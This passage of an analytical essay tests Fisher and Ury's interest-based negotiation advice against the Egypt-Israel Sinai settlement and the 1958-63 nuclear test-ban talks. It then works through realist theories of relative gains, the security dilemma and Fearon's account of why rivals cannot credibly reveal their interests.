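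The timetable reduced the damage either side could do by cheating. Israel would withdraw from most of Sinai in five stages over nine months, and the two countries would then establish normal relations. Israel would leave the rest within three years. Egypt would therefore have to start normal relations before it got all of Sinai back, and Israel would still hold some land if Egypt did not. Israel lost that protection after the last withdrawal, in 1982. From then on, it could retake Sinai only by war, even though Egypt could still quickly recall its ambassador.

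### What the Sinai story leaves out

Egypt and Israel had lived with demilitarised zones for four years before Camp David, though Fisher and Ury's version might suggest that someone there thought of them by asking the right question. Under the disengagement agreement of January 1974 (text at ibiblio), United Nations troops stood between the two armies, and Egypt limited its forces between its front line and the canal. A second agreement, in September 1975, moved Israel's army farther east and let non-military cargoes for Israel through the canal. Its text (in a collection from Indiana University Press) describes it as a "significant step" but not a final peace. By 1978 each government had some evidence that the other would respect an agreed line in the Sinai.

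The United States also paid for much of the 1979 agreement. Congress approved about $4.8 billion in loans and grants for the two countries that year, including $800 million for Israel to replace its Sinai air bases with new ones in the Negev. Israel was also giving up oil wells. JTA's *Israeli-Egyptian Peace Treaty Rests on Six Basic Elements* lists Israel's right to buy Sinai oil among the main terms, and the United States promised to help supply Israel if it could not buy enough elsewhere. The United States also promised to consider strong measures if Egypt broke the treaty. These promises gave Israel things it wanted that Egypt could not have provided.

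Egypt had changed sides as well. Sadat expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in 1972 and ended Egypt's friendship treaty with Moscow in 1976. The CIA observed in a secret assessment that, when Sadat signed, no country likely to support the Arabs against Israel was supplying or advising Egypt's military. Egypt was coming to depend on American weapons and spare parts, which Washington could withhold. The tank limits were more reassuring to Israel because Egypt's arms supplier was Israel's own ally.

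The treaty also improved Israel's position against its remaining enemies, since Syria could no longer count on Egypt, which had the largest Arab army, to open a second front. Israel therefore gained relative power, largely at the expense of states that were not at Camp David. The Arab League suspended Egypt's membership.

The Palestinians were not at Camp David either. Israel had also held the West Bank and Gaza since 1967, and it agreed at Camp David to negotiate self-rule for their residents. According to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel-Egypt Peace Treaty* (1979), this commitment was in a letter from Sadat and Begin, outside the treaty itself. The treaty binds each side to carry out its obligations whatever any other party does. Israel could have peace with Egypt without leaving the West Bank, and the talks on self-rule produced no agreement.

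Asking why each side wanted the West Bank would not have produced a settlement like the one in Sinai. Begin wanted security there, but he also regarded the territory as part of the Jewish homeland, and the Palestinians wanted to govern it themselves. A demilitarised zone can ease a neighbour's fear of attack, but it cannot resolve competing claims to the same land. The West Bank is also full of towns and lies within artillery range of Tel Aviv, so it could not provide an empty buffer like the Sinai desert.

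Bordone recalls that Fisher's advice helped the negotiations that led to the Camp David accords. *Getting to Yes* recounts how the Americans there followed a procedure he recommended, in which a mediator asks both sides to criticise one draft and keeps revising it. He and Ury were not neutral witnesses, but the annex supports their main point. Egypt and Israel did exchange land for limits on forces, and no line through Sinai would have served both as well. The book leaves out how much had to happen before the exchange was possible.

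### Three inspections or ten

The test-ban talks began in Geneva in October 1958 among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Together, the three had set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere in five years. A complete ban would be difficult to verify because instruments outside a country could detect most explosions in the air, but a small one underground was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

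Fisher and Ury write that the Soviet Union finally agreed to three inspections a year, while the United States insisted on at least ten. They say the talks collapsed even though nobody knew whether an inspection meant one visitor for a day or a hundred for a month. In their view, the two sides had made little effort to design inspections that would intrude as little as possible.

The fullest account of the dispute is *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a history of the talks. The proposed numbers of inspections changed more than Fisher and Ury suggest.

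| Date | Inspections a year the US and Britain wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | None |

TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* adds that the American demand fell to seven inspections a year in February 1963. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy had privately authorised William Foster, his chief arms control official, to settle for five. The real gap was therefore about two inspections, which seems at first to support Fisher and Ury's case.

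A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator Arthur Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev later complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and then looked foolish when Washington asked for more. After that he could hardly raise the number without looking foolish again. Fisher and Ury warn that leaders who have argued for a position come to defend their own standing along with it.

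The numbers were not arbitrary. The Soviets had at first demanded what amounted to a veto over every inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the parties could get around the veto by agreeing on a fixed number of inspections in advance, with no need to vote on them. The Americans then tried to derive the quota from seismology, and at one stage asked to inspect a fifth of the events their instruments could not identify. An American *Background Paper* from the Geneva talks rejected any quota based on a "purely political decision".

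The Americans cared about the number of inspections because more visits gave a better chance of checking the site of a secret test, but they could accept fewer if there were fewer unexplained events to check. As an invented example, suppose that seismographs record 60 unexplained events in the Soviet Union in a year, and that one is a secret test. Three visits chosen at random have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and ten have about 17 per cent. If better instruments rule out 45 of the events as earthquakes, the chances rise to 20 per cent with three visits and about 67 per cent with ten. American demands did fall, partly because research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than the US Air Force had estimated.

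In the example with 15 remaining events, seven inspections would be more than twice as likely as three to reach the test. That difference mattered to a government trying to deter cheating, though perhaps not enough to justify losing a treaty. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published in March 1963, dismissed the difference between seven inspections and three as of no real significance to either country.

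### Had anyone defined an inspection?

The Americans had at least outlined how an inspection would work. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records talks with two Soviet diplomats in 1963 and has an American paper on procedure attached. Inspectors could search roughly 700 to 800 square kilometres around the suspected site, fly over it at low altitude, examine the ground for radioactive debris and drill if necessary. Under one proposed formula, half the team would be American or British and half would come from countries allied with neither side. Soviet observers would watch them work, and there could be special arrangements for secret military areas and for travel to the site.

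The paper only partly answered Fisher and Ury's question, because it did not specify the team's size and the length of a visit would depend on conditions at the site. But it contradicts their suggestion that the negotiators hardly tried to design a procedure. According to the CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had already included site inspection in their proposed control system.

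The two sides had no agreed definition of an inspection. Soviet diplomats wanted to settle the number of inspections, while Foster argued that a number was worthless if Moscow could use the procedure to block them. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these meetings, the American and British diplomats complained that the Soviets would not clarify their views on verification. The Soviets ended the talks after ten meetings in January.

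One exchange on 16 January looks like a missed opportunity. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet diplomat, asked what changes in the procedure would allow the Americans to accept fewer inspections. Foster might have answered that fewer would be enough if the teams could search a larger area, or if more seismic stations narrowed down where to look. Instead he replied that Washington had already halved its demand and that it was Moscow's turn to move. He was negotiating over positions, as Fisher and Ury describe, although a few minutes earlier he had explained how the procedure and the number of inspections were connected.

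### What the numbers did not hide

Even if Foster had given a better answer, Soviet secrecy would still have been an obstacle. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than its leaders implied. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's memoirs, which say that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Limits on the inspectors' movements could have protected particular bases, but nobody could know in advance where the next suspicious tremor would be. The Soviet Union also relied on its rival's ignorance, and even a team that saw little could learn something.

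Washington also wanted inspections for reasons other than catching secret tests. President Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had valued them as a way of putting "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. The Soviets called this spying, and the Americans offered safeguards in response. When American and British negotiators repeated the offer in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev compared it to a cat promising not to eat mice. He was right that Washington hoped to learn about more than explosions, although not every Western scientist who favoured inspections was a spy.

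Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Conservatives in both parties already thought his proposals were too weak, so a number of inspections low enough for Khrushchev to accept might have failed in the Senate. Fisher and Ury's advice to ask what choice the other leader faces would have helped each side see this, but it would not have won Kennedy the votes.

Other officials did not want testing to stop at all. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that only an energetic programme of tests in all environments could "achieve or maintain superiority" in nuclear weapons. James Goodby, an American diplomat who took part in the January talks, reports that the Chiefs also opposed any treaty that did not let the United States go on testing below some threshold. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*,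 he adds that the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, had never liked a complete ban. A perfect inspection procedure would have removed an argument against the treaty, but these officials would still not have wanted it.

### Leaving underground tests out

The three governments reached an agreement by dropping the part they could not settle, a ban on underground tests. In August 1962 the Americans and British had offered the Soviets two drafts, one banning all tests and one banning them in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Khrushchev rejected both. On 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept a ban in those three environments. When the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016),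 a collection of diplomats' recollections.

Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, verifying compliance did not require anyone to enter another country's territory. An explosion in the air spreads debris across borders and makes sound waves that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. When the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, American sensors identified the first blast almost immediately.

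Both sides had reasons to want even this much. The public feared radioactive fallout, and both governments hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, though they disagreed about which countries' weapons were most alarming. Goodby thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and Moscow's split with China also helped change Khrushchev's mind. In the final talks, the two sides made a small trade based on their priorities, in which the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and the Soviets accepted one allowing a party to withdraw.

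The exemption was a disadvantage for Moscow, which believed that the Americans and British were better at testing underground. But it made the treaty much easier to ratify. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the administration continue underground tests, stay ready to resume other kinds, and improve its monitoring. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. Burr and Montford call the treaty a success for public health, but they conclude that it made underground testing routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

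Fisher and Ury would have done better to use the test ban as an example of the partial agreements they recommend than as an example of two governments failing to define "inspection."

### Why the Sinai trade went further

Egypt could reassure Israel without revealing much about itself. The monitors looked for tanks in open desert where there should have been none, and if Egypt kept its word, they learned almost nothing else. Inspectors in the Soviet Union could have seen for themselves what was there, which would have made them both useful to Washington and dangerous to Khrushchev.

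Egypt and Israel also had the United States to watch the border, pay for new air bases and punish either of them by withholding aid. The superpowers had no such outsider. Eight other countries proposed a compromise on inspections in 1962, but they could not offer or threaten anything that would have changed a decision in Washington or Moscow. Begin had to win over his parliament and Sadat had to contend with angry allies, but neither faced military chiefs who, like those of the superpowers, regarded the activity under negotiation as essential to staying ahead.

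Each treaty left out the matter on which the parties' interests were most opposed, the West Bank in one and underground tests in the other. Israel could give up Sinai without settling who would govern the West Bank, but underground tests were part of the competition that a complete test ban was supposed to end. In 1962 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him that a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it was already ahead. Tsarapkin had defended Soviet testing in 1961 by arguing that Moscow could not let the Americans keep that lead. Better inspections might have shown each government that the other had stopped testing, but they could not have satisfied both the American interest in staying ahead and the Soviet interest in catching up.

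## When the interest is relative power

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff who opposed a test ban in 1963 openly wanted superiority, so there was no hidden interest for a mediator to uncover. If security rivals usually think this way, asking each side why it holds its position will often reveal interests as opposed as their demands, and better drafting won't help. Realists, scholars who explain international politics mainly by power and fear, believe that rivals do usually think this way and have good reason to.

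### Why a state might want to be stronger

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz assumed that no authority stands above states and that their main aim is to survive. In *Reckless States and Realism*, his fellow realist John Mearsheimer argues that states will therefore try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because a lead improves their chances, though it cannot guarantee survival.

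The word "somewhat" matters because Waltz saw power as a means. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he contrasts this view with that of Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist who thought statesmen always seek more power as an end in itself. *The Security Curve and International Politics* quotes Waltz's argument that a weak state may invite an attack that a stronger one would have deterred, but a very strong state may cause others to arm and join forces against it. A state that followed this reasoning would want only a moderate lead.

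Mearsheimer argues that states have reason to keep seeking power until they dominate all the others. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) starts from five assumptions. States have no authority above them, and each has some capacity to attack. None can be certain of another's intentions, which may change. Their most basic aim is to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give every state a reason to fear the others, to rely on itself and to seek as large a military advantage as it can get, because the dominant state is the safest. He calls this view offensive realism and contrasts it with the defensive realism of Waltz and others, in which states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power.

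His argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if neither side bears the other ill will. In the border dispute, A's defence minister may be convinced that B's present government is peaceful, but he can't know who will govern B in ten years, when B may still have the same tanks. Observing B's exercises would reassure him about this year, whereas an army twice the size of B's would also protect A against a hostile future government.

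Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that Mearsheimer neglects economics and so treats national survival as an absolute goal. A government that put survival above everything would keep buying divisions as long as each one made the country slightly safer, and it would have no money for anything else. Real governments stop well before that. Relative power is therefore one interest among several, even for a frightened state, and other interests can outweigh it.

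Mearsheimer thinks rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and settle their worries about cheating, as the superpowers did on arms control. He claims that a state considering a deal has to ask whether it would gain and which side would gain more.

### Grieco's formula

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state might reject an agreement that everyone would keep, because its partner stood to gain more from it. He was answering liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who argued that states could cooperate without a higher authority if they had rules and monitoring to discourage cheating. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". Their fundamental goal, he wrote in a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

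Grieco expressed this as a formula for what an agreement is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its rival's. The number k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1.5, and the state gains 6 while its rival gains 10, the agreement is worth 6 − 1.5 × 4, or 0, to the state.

The formula is easier to use in another form. Multiplying out the bracket gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing everything by 1 + k changes the scale but not the state's choices, since any agreement that was worth more than another, or more than zero, still is. The result is:

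U = own gain − r × other's gain, where r = k/(1 + k)

The relative-gains weight, r, is the fraction of a rival's gain that a state counts as its own loss. A k of 1 gives an r of 0.5, and a k of 1.5 gives an r of 0.6. As k grows without limit, r approaches 1, the value at which the state cares only about the difference between its own gain and its rival's.

If both states have the same r, the total value of an agreement to them is (1 − r) times the sum of their gains. The trade between states with opposite priorities raised each from 50 points to 80. At r = 0.5, that 30-point gain is worth only 15 points to each state. At r = 1 it is worth nothing, because neither has gained relative to the other.

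Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's own description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit its commitment to an arrangement if it thinks its partners are gaining more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 units while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout took this as a fault in the formula, but the fault could equally be in the description, since a state that refused every lopsided deal, however useful, would often weaken itself against other states.

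He also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. This is Fisher and Ury's point about the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). The formula can account for it if V and W measure each state's gain compared with having no deal.

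### Sixteen units to divide

Suppose an agreement between A and B would create 16 units of benefit, which they can divide however they like. Without it, neither gets anything. If A takes x, B gets 16 − x. A will accept if x − r(16 − x) is at least zero, so x must be at least 16r/(1 + r). The same minimum applies to B's share.

| Relative-gains weight (r) | Least a state will accept | Shares for A that both will accept | What an equal split is worth to each |
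|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 16 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.2 to 12.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 to 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 to 8.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 only | 0 |

Concern for relative gains narrows the range of possible agreements but closes it only when r = 1. An equal split is still acceptable then, but neither state has a reason to pursue it. Grieco's k would have to be infinite for r to reach 1, so his formula always leaves something to negotiate about, provided the two sides can divide the gains.

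Suppose a joint project would give A 5 units and B 11. If A counts each unit B gains as a loss of 0.6 (r = 0.6), the project is worth 5 − 6.6 = −1.6 to A, and A will refuse it even though it would gain 5 units. B can save the deal by giving A slightly more than one unit in some other form. Grieco had such remedies in mind. *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* (Milner 1992) quotes his view that international arrangements may collapse if they fail to produce "a balanced sharing among partners of the gains and costs". But if B has nothing to give that A wants, or A doesn't trust B to deliver, the deal fails.

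In practice the range may also close before r reaches 1, because a narrow range leaves little room for error in estimating the benefits. At r = 0.9 each side must get between 7.6 and 8.4 units. The two governments would have to agree on how much each will benefit to within about 5 per cent, and nobody can estimate the military value of a shared technology that precisely.

The two sides may have different values of r. If A's is 0.6 and B's is 0, A will insist on at least 6 units and B will settle for any amount above zero. A could get more by persuading B that it cares more about relative gains than it does, so B has reason to doubt A when A says it can't accept an unequal deal.

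Some scholars think the example assumes away the real quarrel. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a blog post for students, the political scientist Steven Miller follows R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that when states divide something worth fighting over, more for one always means less for the other. He cites the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962 and so gave India less than it wanted. Miller considers any goodwill that followed to be a "dividend" and not part of the division.

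Miller is right about the land, but both governments would also benefit from a quieter border, which is the sort of benefit the 16 units represent. Whether a deal is possible depends on the land and the dividend together. If A and B were negotiating only about which of them should have the stronger army, there would be no 16 units, and the table would not apply to their dispute.

### When mutual restraint breaks down

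Besides dividing a benefit, states face problems in which each decides for itself whether to hold back, and the outcome depends on both decisions. Suppose A and B can each build a new missile or not. If neither builds, each gets 4 points. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, the builder gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A state that cares only about its own points has no reason to build if it expects the other to hold back, because 4 is better than 3. If it expects the other to build, it should build too, because 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides want joint restraint, and each will hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too.

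The next table shows the same outcomes after subtracting r times the other side's points.

| Outcome for a state | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| It alone builds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the other builds | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

Building alone is always worth 3, because the other side gets 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Joint restraint is worth 4 − 4r, which falls below 3 once r is above 0.25. Above that threshold, each state does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do, yet both would still prefer joint restraint to both building. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of how two sides following their own interests produce a result that both dislike. At r = 1 the dilemma also disappears, because joint restraint is no better for either state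 than an arms race.

A state needs more confidence that the other side will hold back well before r reaches 0.25. When r is 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will too. When r is 0.1, it needs to be about 78 per cent sure, and when r is 0.2, about 92 per cent. A fairly small concern for relative gains can spoil an agreement that both governments want, because hardly any government is 92 per cent sure that a rival will hold back.

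Repetition can help states keep an agreement. Suppose A and B face this choice every year at r = 0.5, and if either builds once, the other will build every year from then on. A state that breaks the agreement gets 3 points instead of 2 that year, and 1 instead of 2 in every later year. A state will therefore keep the agreement if it values each year's points at least half as much as the previous year's. At r = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 93 per cent, so the state has to be very patient.

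Liberal institutionalists argued that the prospect of future rounds discourages cheating, and Mearsheimer accepts much of this argument for trade. He doubts that it works for weapons, because a state that suffers a surprise betrayal may not survive to retaliate. Miller adds that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. So an agreement between security rivals has to limit what a single violation can achieve, which the promise of future rounds cannot do. Israel's withdrawal from Sinai set such a limit by proceeding in stages.

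The threshold of 0.25 depends on the payoffs in the example. If building alone earned 2 points instead of 3, restraint would remain the best reply to restraint up to r = 0.5. Anything that makes a secret head start less rewarding raises the threshold, so restraint can hold even when the rivals care more about relative power.

### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that realists had concluded too much from such results. He agreed that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. But he found that the effect is much weaker if the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and weaker still if there are more than two states.

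The joint project that gives A 5 units and B 11 shows why the number of states matters. With only two states and r at 0.6, A refuses. Suppose there is also a third state, C, which gets nothing from the project, and A compares itself with the average of its two rivals. That average is 5.5, so the project is worth 5 − (0.6 × 5.5), or 1.7, to A, and A accepts. By working with B, it falls behind B but moves ahead of C. If A refused, B could take the project to C on the same terms, and A would gain nothing while its rivals gained an average of 8.

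A world with many states of similar strength also offers more possible allies. Mearsheimer replied that such worlds are rare, because even when there have been several great powers, there have usually been only five or six, often of very unequal strength. Snidal's result therefore offers limited reassurance when two rivals are each far stronger than any third state, a case in which he conceded that relative gains have important consequences.

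Snidal's result about situations that are not already a prisoner's dilemma seems to conflict with the missile example, where a modest r was enough to turn an assurance game into one. The conflict is mostly about how often a modest r is enough. An r of only 0.25 is enough when a lone builder does almost as well as each state does under mutual restraint, but r must be much higher when the lone builder does badly. The payoffs in real disputes are not given, so neither Snidal nor his critics could look up which case is more common.

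### When a gain can become a weapon

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell asked why a state should care about its rival's gains. Institutionalists and realists had mostly traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell instead built a simple model that explains a state's concern for relative gains by the conditions it faces, above all how costly it is to use force.

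In a hypothetical case, A and B each hold territory worth 50. If they fight, the winner takes all 100, but both sides suffer losses. They are equally strong, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and neither has a reason to attack. Then they sign a trade agreement that benefits B more. B spends the extra money on its army and raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent.

If the war would cost each side 5, attacking is worth 55 to B, which is more than the 50 it already has. A can now expect only 35 from a war, so it should have turned down the trade agreement unless the agreement was worth more than 15 to it. But if the war would cost each side 20, attacking is worth only 40 to B, and A can let B grow richer without fearing an attack. A wants to keep what it has in both cases, but it objects to B's gain only in the first.

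In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell suggested that Grieco's formula is best read as shorthand for a fuller model of this kind, though Grieco didn't seem to see it that way. On this reading, r summarizes the danger that a rival's gain will cause later, and changes when that danger does. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) also includes the danger in the model itself, by letting two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack.

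If r depends on what the rival could do with its gains, rather than being a fixed part of a state's character, negotiators can try to lower it by finding terms that make those gains harder to use in a war. They can also expect r to differ from one issue to another. A government may count nearly all of a rival's progress in missile guidance as its own loss but hardly mind if the same rival has a good harvest.

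Mearsheimer disagreed, pointing out that nuclear weapons had made war between the superpowers extraordinarily costly, yet the two competed intensely and worried a great deal about relative gains. He also complained that Powell gave no historical examples. The Cold War is a serious problem for the simplest version of Powell's argument, and the test-ban talks are part of the evidence. A defender of Powell could answer that each superpower feared the other might find a way to fight and survive, or might use a lead to bully its allies, so the use of force never quite stopped being an issue.

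There is also evidence that relative gains matter where nobody expects a war. Mearsheimer cites three studies of rich democracies that were allies during the Cold War. Stephen Krasner studied international communications, Grieco studied American and European talks on trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. All three found that governments worried more about who gained most than about cheating. But this evidence fits poorly with a theory based on fear of attack. Powell observed that a relative loss to the European Community could hardly have threatened America's survival. Mearsheimer agreed, and thought commercial rivalry or the human habit of comparing oneself with others might explain such cases.

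### The exchange of 1993

The three scholars answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. According to Mearsheimer, the main assumption was that partners share their gains equally and in proportion to their size, which nearly removes the gaps that realists worry about. Snidal defended his model and added a proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

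Grieco was kinder to Powell, whose model he called constructive, but he thought it left out other reasons for a state to care about relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what scholars gain and lose when they build such reasons into a state's preferences or into the conditions it faces. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as combining elements of realism and its rival.

By then the positions had moved closer together. Keohane admitted that he had made "a major mistake" by giving too little attention to how states divide their gains. Two years later, in a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) still called the question of relative gains "muddled", with some justification. The scholars agreed that states sometimes care about relative gains but disagreed about when, which depends on the particular rivals and goods involved. Milner also criticised the literature for neglecting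 domestic politics. An army may have an r near 1 while the finance ministry's is near 0, and the government's behaviour depends on which of them is winning the argument.

### Safety without a lead

Two states that want only to be safe may still frighten each other, because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Taliaferro, in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, describes how it can draw such states into a spiral of hostility. Suppose state A puts an extra division on alert as a precaution. State B sees a division that could invade and raises two of its own, which A takes as proof that it was right to worry. Even a troop-free border zone that one government regards as purely protective can alarm another that has interests there.

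Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones.

Whether two rivals, A and B, can both be safe can depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose terrain and technology favour the defender, so that an army can hold off an attacker up to twice its size. If A has 10 divisions, both are safe as long as B has between 5 and 20. Now suppose that surprise favours the attacker so strongly that an army is safe only if it is at least twice as large as its rival's. They can't both be safe, because each would need double the other's strength. Their interests are now opposed, even though neither government's motives have changed.

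If A and B can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, they have something to negotiate about even in the second case. They can ban or move back the forces that make a surprise attack work, such as tanks and bridging equipment, while keeping their minefields and fixed guns. Such an agreement, like the Sinai annex, makes both safer without settling who is stronger.

Charles Glaser built a general argument on these ideas in *Realists as Optimists*, published in the same issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's article. He accepted that states must look after themselves, but denied that this always means competing. A state that starts an arms race may lose it, or may win but make its rival so insecure that the rival becomes more dangerous. A state that seeks only security will therefore sometimes serve its own interests better by agreeing to mutual limits.

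Critics doubt how often the conditions hold. Mearsheimer points out that nobody has produced accepted criteria for sorting weapons into offensive and defensive. A tank can lead an invasion or stop one. He does count nuclear weapons as defensive when each side could destroy the other after being attacked. Miller finds Glaser too abstract, and asks how self-help is supposed to lead to cooperation and what the institutions would look like. Both objections have some force, but negotiators can often manage without a general classification of weapons. Egypt and Israel, for example, could agree on how far tanks should be from the border without deciding whether tanks were offensive or defensive.

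### Wanting primacy, and why

When a government says it wants to be the strongest, a negotiator can still ask why. If the answer is safety, being the strongest is only a position, and other arrangements might serve the interest behind it. A state that wants a larger army because it fears a surprise attack may instead accept enough warning of an attack, a limit on the other side's armour, or a force of its own that could survive a first strike.

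The other possibility is that the government wants primacy for its own sake, as Morgenthau's statesmen do, or a leader who cares about standing first among nations. This wish is common. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) starts from the observation that people care strongly about their position relative to others as well as about what they have. If both rivals want to be first, no agreement can satisfy both, because each wants the other to be second. Powell's solution of making war more costly doesn't work either. It removes the danger in a rival's gains, but a government that can't bear to be overtaken will still resent them.

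Such a government may still sign agreements because it thinks it would lose a race, because the race costs too much, or because it wants to avoid a disaster that would hit both sides. In the formula, these other benefits have to be larger than the lost status. The government still wants to be first, so it has reason to look for a way out of the agreement as soon as it thinks it can win.

Offensive realism complicates the distinction. Mearsheimer's states want primacy only to survive. Other means could satisfy them in principle, but they regard every substitute as inferior because a rival's intentions may change. From outside, they look much like states that want power for its own sake. They differ from Waltz's states in how much reassurance they need. No coalition of great powers formed against the United States after the Cold War, which is some evidence that fear of a leading state has limits.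 Glaser argued that two separate lines of realist reasoning could explain why other states might not build up against a state so far ahead.

A state whose rival demands superiority has to judge whether that rival wants safety or dominance, because the same offer can have opposite effects. Limits on both sides' forces may calm a government that wants only to be safe, but one that wants to dominate may treat them as a pause in which to prepare. The Joint Chiefs' wish for superiority doesn't show which they wanted, and Soviet officials had good reason to assume it was dominance.

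## How to tell what a rival's interests are

To find out whether a rival wants safety or dominance, Fisher and Ury would ask it why it makes its demands. The answer is useful only if a rival with different aims would have answered differently. Rivals often have reason to lie, and a rival that is telling the truth may be unable to prove it.

### Why words are hard to believe

War is expensive, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each, and both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both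 that much.

Fearon argues that the two states often can't clear up the disagreement by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for, because each also wants a good bargain. Suppose A is deciding how much of B's territory to seize, and B can first announce what it would go to war over. If a firm announcement made A take less, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight. A knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

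On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was true, but the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because he was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria-Hungary. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. A government with something to hide may therefore be reluctant to ask a rival direct questions.

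Sometimes a state would gain by telling the truth, but doing so is too risky. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than Russia thought, and most historians think they would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger. Japan could have supported the claim by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

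Fearon was writing about strength and willingness to fight, but his reasoning also applies to fears whenever the other side responds to them. If B concedes more to a frightened neighbour than to a greedy one, A gains by sounding frightened. A also gains by hiding what it would concede, as the Americans did in 1963 when they asked for seven inspections a year although Kennedy had privately authorised five. But Khrushchev kept quiet about a real fear, because explaining it would have meant admitting how few long-range missiles he had. B therefore can't correct for A's incentives simply by assuming that A always exaggerates.

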